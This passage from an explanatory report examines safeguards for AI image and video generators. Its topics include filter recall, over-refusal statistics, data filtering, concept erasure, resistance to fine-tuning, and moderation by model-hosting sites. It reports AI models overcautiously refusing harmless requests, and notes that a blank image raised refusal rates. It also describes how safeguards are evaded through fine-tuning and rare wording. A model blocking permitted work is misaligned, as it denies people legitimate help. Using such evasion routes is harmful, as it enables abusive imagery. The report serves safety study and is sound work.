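The share of blocked prompts also depends on what the prompts ask for and how the model responds. A request for explicit sex leaves the generator few safe pictures to make, while a request for election propaganda can produce a harmless picture of a polling station. If the sexual test prompts were also more blatant than the others, the checks would have blocked most of them at almost any threshold. Showing that a threshold is stricter would require measuring how often the checks block harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

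A somewhat fairer comparison leaves out the prompts that ended in a safe picture. Of the remaining prompts, the checks stopped 99.4% of the sexual ones but only 78% of those involving wrongdoing, which covers violent and non-violent offences. Both figures probably overestimate recall slightly, because some blocked requests might have led to safe pictures. The gap could still be due to wrongdoing being harder to detect. Nudity is visible in the picture, but a check for wrongdoing may have to work out whether a diagram would help a criminal.

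The improvement over Images 2.0 is also less certain than it appears in the table. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe pictures shown in any category. The company does not give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts. If so, the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% was from four unsafe pictures to one. The extremism figures are likewise consistent with one unsafe picture among 39 prompts for Images 2.0 and none for Sunburst.

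Sunburst produced safe pictures for more of the prompts than Images 2.0 did (77.0% against 75.2%), and the checks blocked fewer prompts. Flare produced safe pictures for 79.4%, although its unsafe share of 1.41% was higher than Sunburst's. Neither increase in safe pictures is large, but both were statistically significant, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

OpenAI found 0.87% of Images 2.0's outputs unsafe in its April test and 1.64% in its September test. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading. Such percentages are therefore of little use for comparing different companies' products unless both were given the same test.

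### What other companies publish

Google has built similar layers but reveals less about how well they work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists the content the company prohibits and the kinds of tests it ran, including attempts by specialist teams to provoke violations. It compares the model's picture quality with competitors' in detail. It also mentions filters on the product but does not report their recall or the share of pictures that were unsafe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), which covers a smaller model, follows the same pattern.

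The video model Gemini Omni Flash can change what a person in a video says. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) states that the company is restricting this ability while it studies how to offer it safely. Withholding an ability prevents misuse more reliably than a filter because it doesn't depend on detection, but it also prevents all legitimate uses, such as correcting a slip of the tongue in a training video.

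Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, describes checks that OpenAI's two reports do not. Its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers the year to April 2025, says the company compares every uploaded image with a database of known CSAM using hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of image files. This method works well for images that investigators have already catalogued but cannot detect newly generated ones. The company also uses a classifier to detect other sexual material in uploads.

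Human moderators at Stability AI review the content that these filters flag and a sample of what they let through. Reviewing the sample can uncover failures in real use that the designers of a test with invented prompts did not think to look for. Stability AI does not publish what the sample revealed or the recall of its filters. It says it sent 13 reports of CSAM to the US clearinghouse during the year. The number may be this low because few people tried to misuse the service or because the filters missed most of those who did, and nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing the recall.

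According to *Our Approach to Child Safety*, Runway tests its models before release for sexual content involving minors in text, images, video and audio, but only as far as the law on such material permits.

### Biological safeguards on an image generator

OpenAI applies biological-weapons controls to its image generators so that users can't get from a diagram what the chatbot would refuse to write. For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts asking for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make a biological toxin or another dangerous substance. A bioweapons expert examined the results and in a few cases judged the pictures accurate enough to give a novice some help. OpenAI therefore treated the model as having "High" biological capability, the level at which its policy on severe risks requires extra protection. It adapted its biological rules to images and applied them to every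 input and output.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI used the biology questions described earlier instead, and kept the extra safeguards although both models stayed below the "High" level.

This is more reasonable than it may look, because the two tests measure different things. A model may fail many expert-level questions and still draw one diagram that clarifies a difficult step, so the result for Images 2.5 doesn't disprove the expert's finding about its predecessor. The precaution should also block little legitimate work, because few people need detailed pictures of how to make a toxin. Biology teachers and researchers would be the most affected.

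The evidence for the danger is limited. OpenAI does not report how many pictures worried the expert, or whether a novice could have found the same information in a textbook, which an estimate of marginal risk would require. It tested the check on 772 images for the 2.0 release but gives no accuracy figures, reporting only that recall and precision (the share of blocked items that broke the rules) were comparable to those of its text safeguards.

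Google instead tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model when it released the two image models, and found that Gemini had not reached the company's critical thresholds. Google DeepMind concluded that the image models were unlikely to reach them either. This is a sensible inference about a model's knowledge, but weaker evidence about whether a picture can communicate that knowledge better than text, which OpenAI's expert review was meant to assess.

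### Harms that a policy may not name

Recall measures the share of policy violations that a check catches, so it doesn't account for harms the policy leaves out. A check can have perfect recall and still let through every picture that causes such a harm. For example, none of the named categories in OpenAI's test is about misleading health information.

Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images*, tested ten popular image generators on this kind of content in May 2025. Their prompts covered five themes: tanning beds as healthy, overweight people as lazy and ugly, alcohol in pregnancy as safe, vaping as healthy, and teenagers as cool because they smoke. They wrote ten versions of a prompt for each theme and submitted each version twice to every generator, for a total of 1,000 submissions. Two reviewers independently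 judged whether each picture conflicted with public health guidance. They agreed in 97% of cases, and a third reviewer decided the rest.

The generators produced a potentially harmful picture in 521 cases and a harmless one in 115. They refused the other 364 requests, usually without explanation. In 100 attempts each, ChatGPT produced no harmful pictures, Adobe Firefly produced 9, Google's Gemini produced 64, and a generator called Reve produced 98.

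Several products were strict on one theme and lax on another. Ideogram produced a picture stigmatising overweight people in only 1 of 20 attempts, but produced one of teenagers smoking in all 20. Recraft produced no pictures of teenagers smoking but made 19 adverts for tanning beds. Gemini almost always refused to present alcohol in pregnancy as safe, yet it made 18 of the 20 vaping pictures. We would expect this unevenness if the filters worked from lists of forbidden subjects, but Chu and colleagues could not see the filters, so they could not tell whether a safeguard had failed or no rule existed.

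In June 2025 the researchers gave 50 similar prompts to two video generators. The original Sora produced 26 potentially harmful videos, including all ten of teenagers smoking, and Google's Flow produced 15. OpenAI made both Sora and ChatGPT, yet their results differed widely within weeks of each other, so a developer's good record with one product doesn't guarantee a good record with the next.

The companies have since replaced most of these models, so the rankings are out of date. Google's 2026 documents for its image models, for instance, prohibit medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, but the study cannot show how well Google enforces that rule. The researchers also did not try to get around refusals, so a determined user might have obtained more.

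Chu and colleagues conclude from ChatGPT's result that strong protection is technically feasible and that the other companies have not made it a priority. The result is convincing evidence of feasibility, at least for direct requests, but their conclusion about the other companies assumes that those companies ought to block these pictures. Most of the pictures are legal, nobody measured their effect on viewers, and a film-maker may have good reasons to show teenagers who look cool with cigarettes. Refusing to make a single picture of a healthy-looking person vaping is hard to justify by the likely harm. A campaign that produces thousands of such pictures to sell vapes to teenagers is more serious, but reviewing accounts is a better way to find it than checking each picture.

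The study also doesn't show how often ChatGPT's strictness leads it to refuse harmless requests. Eight of the ten generators, including ChatGPT, answered all the control prompts, which had the harmful elements removed. But those prompts were as bland as a request for a picture of a person. A request for a poster warning pregnant women about alcohol would have been a harder test, because it needs much the same picture as the forbidden advert.

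## What can protect a model that anyone can download?

Stability AI released the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence and a filter for sexual images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, conclude that neither was a real barrier, because the company could not enforce the licence and users could easily disable the filter. Users can likewise disable any prompt or output check on a model they have downloaded.

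These checks still help people who want a safe tool, such as a school that runs its own copy. Protection against anyone who wants to remove them has to come from what the model learned in training, how its parameters respond to further training, or the websites that distribute it.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave a subject out of the training data so that the model does not learn to draw it, but deciding what to leave out is difficult. Removing CSAM is necessary but not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately (concept fusion). Removing every picture of a person goes further than necessary. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model whose makers did this and then could not get it to draw people at all, but few users would want such a generator.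 The practical choice is to remove either children or adult sexual content, and removing children does nothing to prevent fake nudes of adults.

Kale and colleagues also used their experiment with blonde people and glasses to measure how few examples concept fusion needs. They trained each model on 4,000 portraits of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 portraits of people with glasses and other hair colours. When the first group was blonde, about 0.1% of the results showed blonde people in glasses after training on 750 portraits with glasses, and 1.5% did after training on 1,000. This sharp rise suggests that an imperfect filter could still prevent fusion if it leaves few enough examples.

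A further test with black hair, in which the researchers this time steered each picture towards both features, was less encouraging. Models combined the features 27% of the time when their training data included 250 portraits with glasses, and 9% when it included only 64. The rate at which a model combines two things by itself is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can get from it. The exact thresholds probably don't apply to commercial generators, which are far larger and are trained on much more varied pictures.

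Creţu and colleagues tested a filter on more realistic data. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting a child from a picture, its caption or both, and the best caught 93.9% of the child images in a hand-labelled sample. They then trained models from scratch on two collections of web images, with and without the filter, and prompted them for a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content because testing for that directly would be illegal. Paid raters judged the results.

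| | CC3M collection | LAION-Face collection |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Child images the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model with hand-written prompts | 15.0 | 15.4 |

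The number of attempts is how many someone needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Needing twelve attempts means that even the model with the better filter produced a child in glasses about 22% of the time.

Filtering made raters less confident that the models' pictures showed a child in glasses. It also made the children look more than seven years older, but at about 15 they still looked like children. This experiment isolates concept fusion less cleanly than the one with hair colours, because some of the children that the filter missed may have been wearing glasses.

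Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) cancelled most of the benefit of filtering. After fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more than its unfiltered version. Fine-tuning to depict one particular child worked about equally well on filtered and unfiltered models.

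Even a perfect filter on the training data would not stop someone from adding the missing content later by fine-tuning. To simulate such a filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so it could not have been in the training data. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

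Removing pictures of children from the training data also makes a model worse at lawful pictures. The filter discarded 27% of CC3M, although only about 7% of it shows children, so roughly three in four discarded pictures had no child in them. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women looked more like paintings. Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older. A model that cannot draw children is also of little use to a family or a publisher of picture books.

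### Removing adult content instead

Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later searched CivitAI, a popular site for sharing adapted generators and their output. They found more than 179,000 results for sexual images from version 1 and 128 from version 2. They also found 37,075 sexual models adapted from version 1 and 186 from version 2.

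Most of the gap in models is due to popularity. Version 1 had 0.49 sexual models for every ordinary one and version 2 had 0.20, which implies that version 1 also had about 80 times as many ordinary models. The roughly 2.5-fold difference between these ratios is better evidence that the filter worked. Even this comparison may be misleading, since the filter was probably one reason people avoided version 2. Users complained that version 2 was bad at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity, so some of the uses it lost were lawful.

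Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *PATRONUS*, giving both generations three sets of prompts designed to produce sexual images. With five tries per prompt, version 1.4 produced an unsafe picture for 40%, 47% and 85% of the prompts in the three sets, and version 2.1 for 32%, 15% and 21%. Filtering adult content therefore seems to make misuse by prompting harder, though how much harder depends on the prompts.

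The quality of the filter matters too. Alibaba says it scored and filtered all the training data of its Wan 2.1 video model for inappropriate content. But Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan models were among the most popular for sexual videos, and Alibaba did not answer their questions about how the filter worked.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large model on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to suppress a subject after training, known as concept erasure. Some methods use the two predictions that steer a diffusion model, $c$ with the prompt and $u$ without it. They train the network so that $c$ is close to $u$ for a forbidden subject. The program then has almost no difference $c - u$ to amplify, so the subject does not appear. Other methods alter the attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture.

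Many methods for removing a subject from a model need only a written description of it. This is useful for child safety because developers do not have to handle illegal images. But Kale and colleagues point out that these methods cannot guarantee complete removal, and that unusual prompts can still bring the subject back.

Fine-tuning also tends to undo erasure, even when the user doesn't intend it to. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how adapting a model to draw a particular subject or style can weaken or reverse the erasure. Someone who trains a downloaded model to draw their dog might unknowingly restore its ability to draw nudes.

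The researchers traced part of the problem to attention heads, the small units that make up the attention layers. Some heads change little during ordinary fine-tuning. If the developer has altered these heads to erase a subject, fine-tuning tends to return them close to their original state. Their method therefore leaves the stable heads unchanged and erases the subject by altering other parts of the network. They report that the erasure lasts longer under several kinds of fine-tuning. However, they designed the method for users who fine-tune a model for unrelated purposes, so it may be less effective against someone trying to recover the erased subject.

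Many erasure methods are harder to apply to newer models because they rely on a separation between processing the prompt and drawing the picture, and recent generators process both together. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead detects risky words while the model is drawing and reduces their influence. On a set of test prompts for FLUX, a recent open-weight model, this cut the share of sexual results from 100% to 45.9%. The method assumes that the user cannot alter the model or its defences, so it can help safeguard a hosted copy of an open-weight model but not a downloaded one.

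### Making a model resist retraining

A developer can also train a model to resist retraining. The developer makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes it on forbidden images as an attacker would, and measures how well it draws them. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, and repeats the process many times with different simulated attacks. Training on harmless images between rounds preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

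Li, Pang and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also trained the decoder, which turns the compressed picture into pixels, to return an almost blank image when the picture is sexual. This works like an output check, but the user cannot simply delete it, because the model needs its decoder to produce any picture.

The protected model withstood fine-tuning on up to 2,000 sexual images for up to 500 parameter updates before it began to fail. Two earlier erasure methods failed after fewer than 20 updates with 200 images. The defence hardly changed the quality of harmless pictures and blocked only about 1% of harmless requests.

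This is a large improvement over erasure alone, but a determined group can collect 2,000 images without much difficulty. One person who succeeds can also share the result, so other users do not have to repeat the work. This kind of resistance is most useful against individuals who experiment alone.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) shows that the length of the simulated attacks used to prepare a generator can determine whether its protection survives retraining. The researchers studied a scheme in which people add an almost invisible pattern to their photos before posting them, and a generator that recognises the pattern spoils any attempt to edit the photo. An attacker who retrained an ordinary version of this generator removed the protection in one pass through the attacker's training images. Preparing the generator with short simulated attacks made no difference,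 but after preparation with longer ones, the protection lasted for all 20 passes the researchers tried.

The longer preparation also made the model less faithful to ordinary images. A standard measure of fidelity fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, meaning the average squared error roughly tripled. This loss affects everyone who uses the model. The researchers did not test an attack designed to defeat their defence, and they describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

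These methods also face a legal obstacle with CSAM, because they usually need examples of the forbidden images, which developers generally may not train on. Kale and colleagues suggest a model that users could fine-tune on images of children or on adult sexual content, but not on both. Researchers have hardly explored this approach.

### Do developers' choices shape abuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that abuse follows predictably from how developers release their models. In their view, if a developer trains a realistic video generator without effective filtering, adds no lasting safeguards and publishes the weights, it contributes to harm it could have foreseen and reduced.

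Kamachee and colleagues take their main precedent from the history of image generators. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model, with filtered training data and checks on prompts and outputs. The researchers found no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make non-consensual intimate images of particular individuals. Stable Diffusion followed four months later with open weights and poorly filtered training data. Users soon adapted it to produce sexual images, and new tools let them depict a specific person from a few photos.

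The most widely abused version was Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* describes its history. Runway released the model in October 2022, building on university research and using computing power from Stability AI. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. In June 2023 Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to make CSAM. In December the Observatory found CSAM in the training data.

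LAION, the nonprofit behind the collection, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Cleaning the collection did not change models already trained on it. Around the same time, Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. Thorn thinks Runway probably took it down. Other sites still offered copies, and adaptations of the model remained the most popular tools for making AI-generated CSAM in the offender communities that Thorn monitored.

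This history strongly suggests that an early release can have lasting effects. It does not show which decision mattered most, because DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in training data, checks and openness. Thorn doubts that better practice by the original developers would have been enough. It considers cleaning the data essential, but expects this would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had taken similar care.

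For video, Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular open-weight model families in late 2025. Wan models accounted for 16% of the results in three general Reddit forums and 40% in three sexual ones. On CivitAI, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos but also 91% of the others. Sexual use was concentrated on a few models, but on CivitAI the simplest explanation is that most people who made videos of any kind used Wan.

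The ten developers' technical reports mentioned very few safeguards, and none mentioned testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. But reported safeguards do not predict sexual use well. The report on LTX-Video mentioned none, yet the model accounted for 11% of the results in the general Reddit forums and less than 1% in the sexual ones. The report on Wan mentioned filtering. Differences in picture quality, ease of use and release date may matter more, and a developer may have safeguards that it does not report.

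The counts are also limited because they cover sexual content in general, much of which may be lawful adult content, and measure search engine results rather than the number of victims. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't link particular safeguards to later harm because developers provided too little information. Their evidence is stronger support for the claim that developers could have foreseen the abuse than for any estimate of how much abuse a given safeguard would have prevented.

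### Is it too late to hold back new models?

Open release has benefits. Researchers used open-weight models for most of the experiments described above, including those that exposed weaknesses in safeguards. Small companies and universities can build on models they could not afford to train, which limits the power of a few large providers. People can edit private photos at home without a company inspecting them. Artists can create images of nudes or battlefields without having to get past a filter that cannot judge their purpose. Kamachee and colleagues accept that openness helps research and spreads power, and they propose better safeguards rather than a ban.

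The main objection to stricter safeguards is that a new model poses little marginal risk if people already have capable models on their computers. A developer who weakens the new one then disappoints lawful users and prevents little abuse. Stable Diffusion 2 seems to support this objection, because people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles still deter many people, especially since many of those who make fake nudes are teenagers. They compare the problem to online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They also argue that the first widely available models set habits and attract communities that build tools around them, so later developers benefit if the early ones are careful.

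The argument about obstacles is weaker for nudifiers. A teenager can use one without technical skill because its operator has already adapted the model, and one skilled operator can serve thousands of customers. The comparison with piracy is about making existing material harder to find, so it supports moderating the sites that share models more than it supports withholding a new model.

A more convincing reply is that marginal risk depends on what the new model can do. Another image generator no better than Stable Diffusion adds little to the risk of NCII, but a much more realistic video generator can produce abuse that older tools could not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, discovered 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Such a steep rise implies that there were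 very few of these videos in 2024 and that new models still added risk despite the tools already available. The case for caution is therefore strongest for developers whose open models can do something new.

A cautious developer can release a model in stages, first offering it as a hosted service, then letting customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and publishing the weights only after studying how people misuse it. Lawful users have to wait longer for the weights, and hosting may be too expensive for a university or a small company. Those developers can still test a fine-tuned copy before release, which is much cheaper than hosting.

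### What hosting sites screen and remove

Model-hosting sites cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but they affect how easily others find a harmful model. They also host adapters, which are small files that change what a larger model generates. CivitAI reported that people trained 446,000 adapters with its tools in 2024.

In May 2025 CivitAI banned models designed to recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. The ban also excluded lawful models, such as one an actor had agreed to. It still seems proportionate, because a hosting site can rarely verify consent and people who want to depict themselves can train a private adapter.

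Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules prohibited sexual content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some of the models still stayed available there for nearly five months despite several removal requests. A ban on one site can thus move models to other sites that don't enforce similar rules.

According to Kale and colleagues, most sites act only after someone reports a model. Some also block files that match the digital fingerprints of models known to be optimised for CSAM. This takes little computation and almost never blocks a lawful file, but it recognises only exact copies. Comparing a suspicious model with the original it came from might reveal what it has been further trained to do, but researchers have done little work on this for image generators. Prompting the model to generate CSAM would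 be the most direct test, but it is illegal.

Sites therefore have to rely largely on names, descriptions and sample pictures. In January 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched CivitAI and Hugging Face for terms often associated with abusive models and found more than 26,000 results. They note that a match does not prove a model is abusive, since some of the terms are also common in innocent descriptions. Deleting every match would remove many lawful models. Sites would do better to use the terms to choose which models a human moderator examines first, ideally before anyone can download them.

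Thorn reports that several leading technology companies and child-safety groups agree on a stricter rule, under which sites would suspend any model capable of producing CSAM until its developer has added safeguards. The rule needs a precise definition of "capable". A definition that includes whatever a model could do after fine-tuning might exclude almost every good image generator. It is much more practical to count only what the uploaded file can do, and the rule would still cover Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to Thorn, companies have been slow to act partly because they often do not know which models are dangerous and partly because they profit from offering more models.

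## How can a harmful prompt be told from a harmless one?

The provider of a hosted model can refuse any request, but it often can't tell from the wording alone whether it should. Swapping a coat for a swimsuit is routine if the wearer is a comic-book heroine, but abusive if she is a classmate whose photo the user has uploaded. The provider's safety checks have to use other evidence to distinguish such cases, and they will sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones.

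### Similar words, different pictures

The table pairs five ordinary tasks with harmful requests that could use nearly the same words. It assumes a service that permits artistic nudity.

| Task | Harmless request | Harmful request | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-drawing class | A charcoal nude of an imaginary adult | The same drawing with a colleague's face | Identity |
| Breastfeeding guide | A picture showing how to hold the baby | A stranger's feeding photo, edited to expose more of her | Requested change |
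| Swimwear advert | An adult model in a glamorous pose | The same pose by a model who looks like a child | Apparent age |
| Medical diagram | A labelled drawing of a breast examination | A sexual scene with medical labels added | Finished picture |
| Costume change | A cartoon character in a swimsuit instead of a coat | The same change to a classmate's photo | Uploaded image |

A filter that blocked the words "nude" and "breast" would stop three of the harmless requests. It could also miss the edit of the classmate, which a user can request without either word.

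Wording can reveal a harmful purpose, but a stated harmless purpose is weaker evidence, because anyone can claim to be illustrating a medical textbook.

An uploaded image shows whom an edit would affect, but a model may also react to the presence of any image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image to 1,319 harmless requests raised the share refused from 5.8% to 23.0% for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and from 4.5% to 15.6% for Gemma-3-12B. Both models also refused more of 655 harmful requests. A blank image contains no evidence about harm, so the models had become stricter with harmful and harmless requests alike. These models read text and images to answer questions and don't generate images, but a provider that uses a similar model to check prompts should measure its errors separately for requests with and without uploads.

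A person's name or portrait does not show that they consented, so a verified opt-in such as Sora's cameo feature is valuable. A figure's apparent age matters whatever age the prompt gives, since a user can describe a childlike figure as 25.

A check has to compare the original image with the result to judge the requested change. Brightening a beach photo leaves the swimwear as it was, but putting someone from an office photo in the same swimwear sexualises them. A check of the finished images alone might treat both edits alike.

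Account history can reveal a pattern of misuse, but it can also mislead. A nurse who makes teaching materials may have many anatomical images in her account, and a system that only counts sexual flags would treat her as a repeat offender. A system can detect explicit content that the generator added without being asked only by checking the finished image.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

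The simplest way to check a prompt is against a word list, which is fast and inexpensive to run and lets the provider explain every block. But words such as "nude" have many innocent uses. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), an audit of several image generators, found that prompts based on famous paintings were more likely to succeed without the word "nude", while similar prompts containing it were flagged immediately. One generator moderated 83% of the prompts about artistic nudity in some way.

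Word lists also miss harmful requests that use unfamiliar words, and training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained image-generating models to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The models refused most prompts containing the word "feet". But when the researchers used a rare expression for feet, one that a developer might not think to test, all but one of the models drew them every time.

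A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text or images in fixed categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that other companies can use for free. The classifier's "sexual" category excludes sex education and wellness, so in principle it can tell a breastfeeding guide from pornography, which a word list cannot do.

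OpenAI tested the classifier on text, using a measure that combines recall and precision, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This supports the earlier suggestion that sexual content is easier to detect than some other harms.

Fixed categories can also leave serious gaps. The classifier has no category for consent, so it can't separate non-consensual intimate imagery from lawful adult content. Its category for sexual content involving minors covers text but not images, so an image service needs another check for such images.

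Classifiers are also difficult to adapt to new rules. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) explain in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* that classifiers trained on preset policies often need extensive retraining to apply new ones, and that customers rarely have many examples of what they want to block. They instead show the model its reasoning about similar earlier cases.

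Another approach is to give a reasoning model the written policy along with each request. *SingGuard* (2026) describes such a model, which reports whether the content is safe and which rule it breaks, and can explain its reasoning. A provider can then allow artistic nudity in one product and prohibit it in another by changing the policy.

Real policies contain exceptions and conditions, which a model has to apply in the right order. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) therefore breaks policies into small rules and tests whether models can identify how the rules interact. For example, an exception for breastfeeding might override a ban on nudity, but only if the user is not altering a real person's photo. A model could recognise the nudity and the breastfeeding and still reach the wrong decision if it doesn't apply the condition.

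OpenAI trained the reasoning model behind its Images 2.5 checks to consider the user's intent as well as the policy. It also changed its evaluations to focus more on whether a picture could do real harm and less on whether it fits a forbidden category. This approach suits the paired requests above better, but it relies on more judgement, which makes decisions harder to predict.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this by rewarding their model for accurate but concise reasoning. They trained versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to check text, images, video and audio.

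These methods work best in combination. A provider can reserve word lists for terms with almost no innocent use, run a classifier on every request, and send the uncertain cases to a reasoning model. If 2% of requests are uncertain, the reasoning model, which takes more compute, runs on only that 2%.

### How sure should a check be before it blocks?

Suppose a check estimates that a request has a probability $p$ of leading to harm. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of blocking a harmless request and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_{\text{false}}$, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Allowing the request has an expected cost of $pC_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

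$$pC_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)C_{\text{false}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking falls to a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability of harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and 99 out of every 100 requests exactly at that threshold are harmless. Low thresholds make most sense for CSAM and NCII, where a miss is especially harmful.

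The formula also shows why several weak signals can justify a block when one cannot. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that some feature of the wording is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. A request with this feature has about a 2% chance of being harmful, which exceeds a 1% threshold but not a 10% one. If the uploaded photo adds a separate signal of the same strength, the probability rises to about 29%, which exceeds both. This works only if the signals are independent, so a prompt that mentions a woman and a photo that shows one should not count as two signals.

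Providers rarely know these quantities exactly. A classifier's score of 0.1 doesn't necessarily mean a 10% probability of harm, so the provider needs to review a sample of real requests with that score to see how many were harmful. The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the product and its users. For example, a wrongful block does more harm to a doctor who needs a diagram than to someone trying out a joke.

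OpenAI built a classifier to recognise children in photos uploaded to GPT-4o's image generator, and tuned it to label borderline cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults. One in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. At launch, users could not edit photos of people the classifier took for children, so a young-looking woman of 25 might have been unable to change the background of her own portrait.

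### What Sora 2's error rates would mean in practice

OpenAI published figures for both kinds of error for Sora 2. Testers wrote thousands of prompts meant to get around the rules, and a version of the model that did not refuse requests turned them into videos. OpenAI then measured how many of the unsafe videos its checks blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through. The last column of the table assumes that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in each category.

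| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos passed | Harmless blocks per harmful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, no real likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 |
| Sexual, real likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 24 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 32 |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 14 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 9 |

The checks did better on both measures when a sexual video showed a real person's likeness. A lower threshold alone can't explain this, because it would have blocked more harmless videos too. Either the likeness gave the checks useful evidence or the test videos were easier to judge.

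A million requests at this rate would include 1,000 harmful ones. For sexual content without a real likeness, the checks would block about 960 of these and miss 40. They would also block 3.8% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 38,000. Only about 1 in 40 blocked requests would be harmful, even though both figures in the table are above 96%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block. If it is 9 times as bad, stopping 960 harmful requests justifies up to 8,640 wrongful blocks, so a check that causes 38,000 is worse than no check. If it is 99 times as bad, stopping the same 960 requests justifies about 95,000 wrongful blocks, and the check is clearly justified.

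The true number of wrongful blocks is probably much lower than 38,000. The testers were trying to provoke violations, so even their harmless prompts tended to come close to breaking the rules. Most ordinary requests are for things like pets and birthday cards, which few filters wrongly block as pornographic.

OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-4o's image generator show how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. The prompt and output checks let through 94.1% of harmless requests written by human testers, but 99.6% of those in a set designed to resemble real use. At the higher rate, a million harmless requests would include about 4,000 wrongful blocks, compared with 38,000 for the other product, which had different checks. However, a slightly smaller share of the realistic prompts avoided an unsafe result (92.9% against 95.5%).

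The choice of prompts also affects whether an extra safeguard looks worthwhile. When OpenAI let GPT-4o itself refuse requests as well, the share of testers' prompts that avoided an unsafe result rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the realistic prompts, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. A provider that looked only at the testers' prompts might reject a safeguard that most users would hardly notice.

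### How often do image generators refuse harmless requests?

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a large test of over-refusal for image generators. They used a language model to write prompts that sound risky but are harmless, and kept those that another model often refused. This produced 4,600 prompts in nine categories. They tested image generators on 1,800 of these and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. The table counts a harmful prompt as handled safely if the generator refused it or drew a picture that AI judges considered harmless.

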